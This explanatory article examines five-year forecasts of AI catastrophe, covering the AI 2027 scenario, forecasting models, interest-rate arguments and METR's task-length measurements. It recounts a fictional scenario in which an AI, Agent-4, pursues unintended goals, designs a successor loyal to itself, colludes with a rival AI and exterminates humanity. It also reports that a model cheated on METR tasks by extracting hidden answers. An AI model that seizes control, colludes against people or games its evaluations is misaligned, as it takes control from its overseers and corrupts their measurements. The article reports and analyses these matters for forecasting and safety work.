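# Why a five-year forecast of AI catastrophe may be too short, and why AI timelines are so uncertain

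## What does a five-year forecast of AI catastrophe claim?

A five-year forecast of AI catastrophe is a prediction that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction, or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future, within about five years of the forecast. Most such forecasts come from people who work on AI safety, and who reason in similar ways. AI companies are trying to build systems far more capable than any person. Nobody yet has a reliable way to give such a system the goals its makers intend. A system with other goals might take control, and people might be unable to take it back. Someone can accept this reasoning and still doubt that all of it could happen within five years.

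Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, made one of the best-known such forecasts in February 2024. He told The Guardian that humanity's remaining timeline looked to him more like five years than 50, but could be two years or ten. This is a loose estimate, since he was comparing two round numbers and his range runs from February 2026, which has passed, to February 2034. Lamont (2024) wrote up the interview in *Robot Wars* for The Guardian Weekly, whose editors left out the range when they introduced Yudkowsky above the article as the academic who says "humanity has five years left".

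*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, gives a far more detailed forecast, describing the coming years almost month by month. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

### The story in *AI 2027* and the claim behind it

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI models to do AI research. In early 2026 the models speed up the company's algorithmic progress by half; by January 2027 a newer model can triple it. Over 2027 the models go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming every human at every task. By then one of them, Agent-4, has developed goals its makers never intended, and it starts designing a successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's researchers catch it, and the scenario then splits into two endings. In the "race"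 ending, with a Chinese rival two months behind, a committee of company and government officials votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. Its successor wins over the US government and then the armed forces. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace deal that serves only themselves, and jointly design a system to replace them both. In mid-2030 that system releases biological weapons in major cities because the remaining people are in the way of its factories and solar panels, and drones kill the survivors. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a design whose reasoning people can read, outside researchers help to align it, and humanity survives, with a small committee in charge of a superintelligence.

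In one of the two branches of AI 2027, humans go extinct a little over five years after the scenario's publication. They lose control much earlier. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of steering their own future.

Kokotajlo and colleagues called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, but they did not claim that their scenario would happen, and they admitted that much of the rest was guesswork. They said the 2027 portion might run five times slower or faster. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland, a co-author, said that detail makes a story more useful to argue with but less likely to come true. The scenario's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began. His median had moved later by the time they published, but the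 whole team still saw 2027 as at or close to the most likely year.

A forecaster's most likely year for AGI can be several years earlier than their median, the date by which they think AGI has an even chance of having arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 6% in 2031, and spreads the other 49% thinly over the following decades. The most likely year, or mode, is 2027, but the median falls late in 2031, and the forecaster thinks there is an 85% chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, were in a milder version of that position. When it was published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's January 2026 post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

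The post was a complaint about the press. The group had just released a new forecasting tool, the AI Futures Model, and The Guardian reported the results in a story that the Irish Examiner also ran, under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The story mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. But it then compared 2027 with the early 2030s for autonomous coding and gave 2034 as the new forecast for superintelligence, from which a reader would infer a slip of up to seven years. The old figure was a mode, while the new one came from running the model with every setting at Lifland's median value. The headlines, however, were about Kokotajlo, whose own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

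The AI Futures Project found the same faulty comparison in The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror, and objected that several outlets had implied a confidence in 2027 that the authors never had. It accepted some of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. The Independent did include Kokotajlo's own "around 2030" and his warning about uncertainty. In the comments under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, one author reported writing to every publication on the list. Only one replied, and it denied any error. TechCentral.ie reported that the scenario might end with humanity wiped out by "the mid-2030s", but the date given in *AI 2027* is mid-2030, about five years earlier.

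### Which event, and which date

Forecasts of this kind give dates for quite different events. A timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated milestone. Two people with the same timeline for one milestone can disagree by decades about another.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress or by being able to take over if misaligned. The Guardian's story treated the two terms as synonyms. An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

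Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. In *AI 2027* it lasts less than a year. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 and a ten-year takeoff shares much of that outlook but does not hold a five-year forecast of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, puts more weight on takeoff than on dates. Its later scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* says that events would unfold in much the same way in 2030 or 2035.

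Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, the best-known five-year story, has published a timeline that shows how wide these distributions are. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median is 2034, so he gives even odds that AGI, let alone a catastrophe, will come after that year. The middle half of his distribution covers 18 years, and the 80% interval that forecasters often quote, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, would be wider still.

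"Catastrophe" is no more precise. Some people who estimate the chance of "doom" mean extinction, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) distinguishes between power-seeking AI systems that do more than a trillion dollars of damage, systems that permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and an existential catastrophe, by which he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A trillion-dollar cyberattack, though a historic disaster, would not make a five-year forecast of catastrophe true. Extinction or permanent disempowerment would, but the two can happen years apart, as they do in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's own forecast in November 2020 was about a different event, the "point of no return",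 which he gave about even odds of coming by 2030.

### The chain of steps

For misaligned AI to bring about a catastrophe inside the window, developers must build a system capable of overpowering humanity. The system must be misaligned. It must try to take control, and it must succeed against whatever resistance people and other AI systems put up. Then it has to finish, so that humanity is extinct or past recovery before the five years are over. The probability of the whole is the probability of the opening step, times the probability of each later step *given that all the earlier ones have happened*:

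P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B) × P(D, given A, B and C)

The numbers below are illustrative, and success and completion share a row.

| Step | A doubter's numbers | A worrier's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A capable enough system exists within five years | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The system is misaligned | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| It tries to take control | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| It succeeds, and finishes inside the window | 0.5 | 0.7 |
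| **Chance of catastrophe within five years** | **1.5%** | **about 24%** |

The two people's totals differ by a factor of almost 16, even though their estimates for any single step differ by at most a factor of three. Moderate disagreements in the same direction are enough to make one person find the forecast fanciful and another find it terrifying.

Only the rows about capability and finishing depend on time. Whether a system is misaligned and inclined to take control depends on what kind of system developers build, whenever they build it. So a person can agree with the worrier about AI and with the doubter about timing. Changing the top row of the right-hand column to 0.2, with everything else the same, lowers the total from 24% to about 8%.

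Carlsmith estimated the probability of a chain like this by 2070, roughly half a century away when he wrote. His premises are that it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and understand how power works (65%); that there are strong incentives to build them (80%); that aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive (40%); that some misaligned ones seek power in high-impact ways (65%); that this scales until humanity is disempowered (40%); and that the result is an existential catastrophe (95%). These probabilities multiply to about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate for the same period to more than 10%.

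Philosophers most directly contest the step from misalignment to an attempt at control. Carlsmith bases this step on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans well will usually have a reason to acquire some. According to *AI 2027*, training that rewards success at long, difficult tasks also reinforces general drives, such as gaining knowledge and power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) counters that the argument needs a strong version of the thesis, in which systems pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, and that the leading defences do not establish anything that strong. If this is right, everyone's estimate in the third row of the table should be lower. A catastrophe would then be less likely at any date, but there would be no added reason to expect it later.

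### What multiplying can get wrong

Yudkowsky has long distrusted this kind of arithmetic, and calls the error he sees in it the multiple-stage fallacy. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a total chance of under 2%. After Trump had done four of the six, Silver's method implied a 25% chance that he would win the nomination, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

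Yudkowsky's main explanation, which the programmer Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that Silver probably pictured each later stage as it looked from the start. He should have pictured it from a world in which Trump had already surprised everyone several times. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a wiki article on the idea, adds that a sceptic who wants a low probability can always list more stages. Since people are reluctant to assign 95% to anything, each extra stage lowers the product of the probabilities.

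The effect can be large. Suppose the odds are even between a world where alignment is hard, in which each of the three later steps has a 90% chance, and a world where it is easy, in which each has a 10% chance. Each step averages 50% across the two worlds, and multiplying those averages gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 36.5%, because a misaligned system is strong evidence that alignment is hard, which makes the next steps likelier too. The correct factors are therefore 50%, 82% and 89%. After multiplying by the doubter's 0.2 for capability, the total is 7.3% rather than 2.5%.

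This objection applies only to bad inputs. The formula is exact, and anyone who conditions each step on the ones before it has answered the objection. Correlation between steps can also make disaster less likely. A clumsy early attempt by a weaker system could alarm governments into restraining stronger ones, in which case getting through one step makes a later one harder. The probability of all the steps together also can't exceed that of the least probable step alone, so a person who gives only a 20% chance to a sufficiently capable system within five years cannot get above 20% by this route, however strongly the later steps are correlated. For a forecast with a deadline this near, that limit matters more than any correlation among the later steps.

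A chain also leaves out any route to catastrophe that doesn't pass through it. For instance, people might use very capable AI to make biological weapons, with no misaligned system involved. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound. But adding up separate routes can inflate the estimate, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes. If ten routes each deserve 0.5%, but a cautious person gives each 2% because 0.5% feels overconfident, the total is 20% instead of 5%.

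### Likely, possible, or worth planning for

Arguments about five-year forecasts often go wrong because one person defends a modest claim while another attacks a bold one. The bold claim is that catastrophe within five years is *likely*. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, comes close to it. According to Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*, he put the chance that humanity does not have a decade at "more than 50%". That forecast covers ten years, so the chance for five could be well under half. His more famous thesis, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, is undated. It is that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will most likely die. He gives high probabilities to the lower three rows of the table and leaves the top one open.

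A much weaker and more common claim is that catastrophe is *possible* within five years. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed, and the International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports his own estimate as more than 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, called 10% over a decade not unreasonable in the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), but insisted that nobody knows how to estimate it. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years comes to about 5% over the first five. The five-year figure would be lower if the danger lies mostly in systems that do not exist yet, as Coxon and Hubinger both think.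 Each says that current models could not cause extinction. The weaker claim is safer to make and harder to test, because five years without a catastrophe would be little evidence against it but would count heavily against a claim that catastrophe was likely.

Five years can also be the right horizon for *planning* even if catastrophe within it is improbable. Members of the AI Futures Project take this position. They say that they cannot confidently predict a year, but that superintelligence might come soon and people should therefore prepare for that. A 5% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of preparation, and a treaty or safety technique that takes four years to develop would come too late if work on it began in year four. But a planner who treats five years as the expected date will abandon research programmes and institutions that need 15 years to produce results, and most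 of the timelines above give a good chance of having those 15 years. The group's forecasts are also better suited to planning than to betting on a date. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, which assumes that no government, shortage or change of mind slows it down.

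## How do forecasters arrive at a date for transformative AI?

Most people who put a date on transformative AI choose a quantity that rises as AI improves, guess how high it has to go, measure how fast it is rising, and work out when it will get there. They differ mainly in the quantity they choose, such as computing power, the length of task that AI can finish, or an AI company's sales. The simplest method only counts years, without measuring AI progress.

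### Counting the years

In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a rule for estimating the chance of success when all we know about a process is its past record. After n attempts without a success, the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is m/(n + m + 1). If each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which gave AI research its name, counts as one failed attempt at AGI, there will have been 70 failures by the end of 2026. AGI would then have a 5/76 chance, or 6.6%, of arriving in the following five years, and a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2097.

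With no failures yet on record, Laplace's rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in 1957, which is too high. In a 2021 report on "semi-informative priors", Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy replaced this starting value with about 1/300, based on how often comparable efforts succeed, such as ambitious research programmes and attempts to resolve famous mathematical conjectures. The simplest version of his method gives a 5/374, or 1.3%, chance of AGI in the next five years. Davidson also tried counting research effort and computing power instead of years, which raised the estimates because both have grown quickly. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, within a range of 1% to 18%.

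The weakness of all these calculations is that they don't account for how close anyone has come to AGI. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Under Laplace's rule, though, 2026 counts the same as 1957, as another year without AGI. Davidson meant his figures as a starting point for people who would then look at the evidence, and they still work as one. To get from 6.6% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence about 14 times likelier if AGI is five years away than if it is not. To get there from 1.3%, the forecaster needs evidence about 74 times likelier.

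### Measuring against the brain

Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg based their forecasts on computer hardware. They estimated how many operations a second the human brain performs and when machines would match it. Moravec, a roboticist, predicted in 1988 that AGI would come in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which recounts this history, says the method has a surprisingly good record for such old predictions.

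In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, focused on the computation needed to train a brain-sized program, because training takes far more than running one. In the "biological anchors" report, Cotra made several guesses from biology. The lowest was the processing one human brain does between birth and adulthood, around 10^24 operations, and the highest was everything nervous systems computed over the course of evolution, around 10^41. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about 10^23 operations to train. Cotra weighted the guesses, projected how fast developers would gain computing power and better algorithms, and got a median date of about 2050.

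As a made-up example, if AGI needs 10^35 operations and developers can afford 10^23, they are short by a factor of a trillion. They would close the gap in about 30 years if their effective resources grew 2.5-fold a year, or in 12 years if those resources grew tenfold a year.

The assumed speed of progress turned out to matter more than the anchors, which span 17 orders of magnitude and rest on an analogy between brains and software. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander finds that most of Cotra's premises have held up well but that the date still looks about 20 years too late. By 2022 Cotra had brought her own estimate forward to 2040. In 2023 Davidson added a term for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and with the newer figures the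 same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project.

### From an Automated Coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project bases its forecast on computation, as Cotra does, but without using the human brain as a reference point. Its AI Futures Model tracks *effective compute*, the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a better algorithm reaches the same ability with half the computation, effective compute has doubled. The model projects its growth from forecasts of chips, staff and AI's own contribution to research. To make this unit less abstract, the group converts it into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite of many benchmark scores. In August 2026 it estimated that the leading model scored 161 and that progress was 15 points a year. It also conceded that treating training compute as a single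 number that determines ability is "increasingly fraught".

The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, a skill the group calls research taste. When AI matches the best human researcher at this too, it reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, and the company no longer needs human researchers. Next comes an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last milestone is superintelligence, which the group defines as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional.

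How long the later stages take depends mostly on how quickly AI's taste improves compared with how quickly new ideas become harder to find. As researchers use up the easy ideas, each further gain takes more effort, but better taste makes each experiment yield more. If taste improves fast enough, every doubling of ability takes less time than the one before, even with no new chips. Otherwise, progress slows and further gains have to wait for more hardware. In December 2025 Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year, and 60% within three. On those odds, even if an Automated Coder arrived in 2028, there would be a 40% chance that superintelligence comes in 2031 or later. In August 2026 the group slowed its forecast takeoffs somewhat, after realising that it had left out the time developers need to train a new model before they can benefit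 from a better algorithm.

No one has measured most of the model's 33 parameters. Some are grounded in data, and the forecasters who built the model call the rest intuitive guesses. They give each parameter a range, run many simulations with values drawn from those ranges, and calculate the share of simulations that reach each milestone by a given date.

### Three ways to fix the first date

Every later step in the model depends on how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The authors originally estimated this using time horizons, the measure of task length that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compiles from software tasks. They estimated how fast the horizon was doubling and guessed how long it would be for an Automated Coder. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, impressed by the model Claude Opus 4.6, lowered that guess from three years of human work to one year, at an 80%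 success rate. With a steady doubling time of four months, his estimate at the time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

The shape of the curve is a larger source of uncertainty. If each doubling is a little easier than the last, the horizon becomes infinite within a few years. If not, it grows steadily, and long horizons take far longer to reach. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), reports that changing the one parameter that controls this can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that usage data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than these curves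 imply.

In August the forecasters added company revenue as a second anchor. They fit a curve from ECI to the annual revenue of the leading AI developer, and guess what that revenue will be when an Automated Coder exists. So far revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points, or about tenfold a year at the present pace. They expect growth to slow and assume five- to sevenfold a year. When revenue grows this fast, even a large error in the guess changes the date fairly little. At sixfold a year, a guess that is wrong by a factor of ten shifts it by only 15 months. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, and neither has much to do with whether AI can replace programmers. A cruder version from December 2025 started with $20 billion of revenue and assumed it would grow 4.1-fold a year, reaching $100 trillion, roughly the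 output of the whole world, around the end of 2031. The forecasters admitted that this was somewhat silly, because every fast-growing technology sector so far has levelled off.

Coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers, is the anchor the authors now trust most. Horizons are easier to measure, but it is clearer what uplift an Automated Coder would bring than what horizon it would have. A forecast based on uplift also depends much less on whether the curve bends upwards.

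### The uplift calculation

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the gain from AI is the uplift minus 1. The simple version of the method assumes that this gain doubles at regular intervals. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's middle guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one guess at a time.

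| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Doublings | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 4.2 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 8 months | 20 | 4.2 | 34 months | June 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |

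The other values come from the full model and from estimates of current uplift. In the model's median case, an Automated Coder has an uplift of 32. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, while Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly the minimum. Even starting from 1.04, an eight-month doubling time gives mid-2032. The date would be much later only if the trend slowed.

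The doubling time matters most here because the whole wait is proportional to it, but the evidence for it is thin. The figure from Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 for a model that the company began using internally the following February. The AI Futures Project counts that as seven months and calculates a doubling time of about two months, which it then raises to 3.5 because the later model was unusually far ahead of trend. But the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. Engineers may also overestimate how much the models help them. The AI Futures Project replies that this would have little effect on the estimated growth rate as long as the exaggeration has not been getting worse. Kokotajlo settled on five months partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher,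 Ryan Greenblatt, who both sense a slower trend.

Kwa's simpler model helps to explain why the gain might grow exponentially at all. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the tasks almost instantly and people do the rest. The work then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, so an uplift of 2 means half the tasks and an uplift of 20 means 95% of them. The gain, uplift minus 1, is f/(1 − f), which is just the odds that AI can do a given task. Kwa assumes that those odds rise as a fixed power of effective compute:

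uplift − 1 = (effective compute / E)^v

where E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks and v is how readily extra capability turns into automation. When effective compute grows at a steady percentage, so does the gain.

The value of v is uncertain. Kwa assumed that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, and allowed a wide range for v. His figures, which cover all AI research and not just coding, imply a doubling time of about 5 to 14 months before AI starts to speed up progress. Kokotajlo's estimate is at the fast end of this range. With a 14-month doubling time, his 21-month wait becomes almost five years.

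Kwa's model has eight parameters and leaves out time horizons and research taste. Although AI never automates all of the work in the model, it does 99% of AI research by 2032 in the median run. After trying variations, Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Most people who doubt a five-year forecast have those exceptions in mind.

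### Adjusting the answer by hand

None of the three authors simply accepts the model's output. Lifland lengthens his timeline for two reasons. First, he thinks the model must contain undiscovered mistakes. In 2025, the group's previous model gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger coding milestone, but he forecast 2030 instead, which he later thought was more accurate. He now makes a smaller adjustment because the new model is better tested. Second, the model assumes that useful training data will improve in step with algorithms, but he suspects that such data could run short where developers can't rely fully on synthetic data.

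Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. One of his worries is that AI might go on getting better at writing code while its judgement and trustworthiness lag behind, and that this would hold back the whole trend. Kokotajlo hardly adjusted anything. The chart in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives these dates for an Automated Coder, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

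| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than May 2028, the date given by the simple sum. His forecast also draws on the other two anchors, and in the full model the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more of the work.

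### Do three anchors make three witnesses?

Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue. He had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they would produce, so he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence. A fourth method gave a roughly similar date. The group estimated that events were moving at about 75% of the speed in *AI 2027*, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. At 60%, it would come in early 2028.

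The anchors rely on different evidence. A flaw in METR's tasks would not affect Anthropic's sales, so the agreement between the anchors makes it less likely that any single data source has badly misled Kokotajlo. But each method also requires him to estimate either the threshold or the speed of the trend, and one general impression of how close AI has come could bias every estimate in the same direction. He based his April change to the time-horizon requirement on such an impression. The authors admit that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, though Lifland did see the output of the simple uplift model before he set his.

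Such correlation removes most of the benefit of having three estimates. If each is typically wrong by two years and their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by 1.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically wrong by 1.9 years, hardly better than a single estimate. The forecasts suggest that the correlation is high, because switching anchors barely changes Kokotajlo's date, while switching from Kokotajlo to Lifland changes it by more than two years. Leaving aside the model's parameters, the AI Futures Project attributes most of the two forecasters' disagreement about the Automated Coder to a "pure vibes-level difference" over how soon progress in coding agents will lead to it.

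The anchors also share the rest of the model, so comparing their results could not reveal a fault in it. A fault appeared within three months. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the fastest of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The error had made the model too slow, although Lifland had been allowing for unknown errors in the other direction.

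The group responded by discarding every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. In the rest, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, nine months before the median Kokotajlo had given in August for an Automated Coder, which is an earlier milestone. When the group also required the simulations to match a slower pace in May 2026, the date moved later. The group also tried several simple extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

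Most of these methods rely on figures from a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the details could help competitors. Even the people who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in more than one way.

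### What interest rates can show

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed a method that needs no opinion about AI at all. Their January 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH*, named after the efficient-market hypothesis, starts from the reasons people save. Someone who expects AI to make everyone rich has little reason to put money aside, since an extra dollar will matter less later. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has no reason to either. In both cases people want to borrow more and lend less, and real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise. A standard formula from economics puts it this way:

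r = ρ + δ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is ordinary impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and θ is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. With impatience at 1%, growth at 2%, θ at 1 and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If growth rose to 30% a year, it would be 31%.

When the three economists wrote, long-dated inflation-protected US government bonds paid between 1% and 2%, from which they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within about 30 years. The method doesn't produce a date by itself, but comparing bonds that mature at different times can show roughly when investors expect a change.

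It is a fair test of the claim that catastrophe is *likely* within five years. The worrier in the earlier table of steps gave it a 24% chance, or about 5.5% a year. If money would be worthless afterwards, a market of such worriers would push real rates up by about 5.5 percentage points, which would be hard to miss. The doubter's 1.5% would add only 0.3 points. A 5% chance would add one point, but government borrowing or a change in central-bank policy can easily move rates by that much. Low rates therefore don't show whether investors dismiss a 5% risk or have priced it in.

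The method's weakest assumption is that investors have thought about transformative AI and would act on their conclusions. Most trade bonds with next year's inflation in mind. If they have overlooked a coming boom, anyone who sees it can bet against long-dated bonds and profit when rates rise, and enough people doing that would correct the price. But an investor who correctly foresees extinction can benefit only by borrowing money and spending it beforehand. Bond prices are therefore a better guide to what informed people think about growth than to what they think about catastrophe.

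## How far can the trend in AI task length be extended?

METR's plot of AI task length is probably the most famous chart in the field, and forecasts that transformative AI will arrive soon often begin by extending its line. Between 2019 and spring 2026, the length of software tasks the best models could finish grew from a few seconds to about two working days. Extending the line to a month or a year of work is much easier than saying what an AI at that point could do.

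### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has a suite of 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

METR measures how long the tasks take by paying skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do them and timing the work. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If METR has no successful times for a task, a researcher estimates its length. The professionals start each task without already knowing the project, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might be much quicker.

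Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, separately for each model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining term, h, is the length at which the model has an even chance, which is its 50% time horizon. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

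horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's fit gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. That corresponds to a β of about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by a third.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

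### The results up to November 2026

METR's first paper on the measure, in March 2025, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) puts the horizon at about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025.

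Task length has grown faster in recent years. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the estimated doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. Changing the tasks was therefore enough to shorten the recent estimates by about a fifth. With later data, the estimated doubling time is about 105 days.

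In May 2026 METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it passes to locate the model's horizon, and it has few that are hard enough. In January only 31 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had human times for five of them, while the other 26 lengths were estimates.

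Cheating has made time horizons even harder to measure. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure and over 270 hours if METR counts it as success. Discarding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

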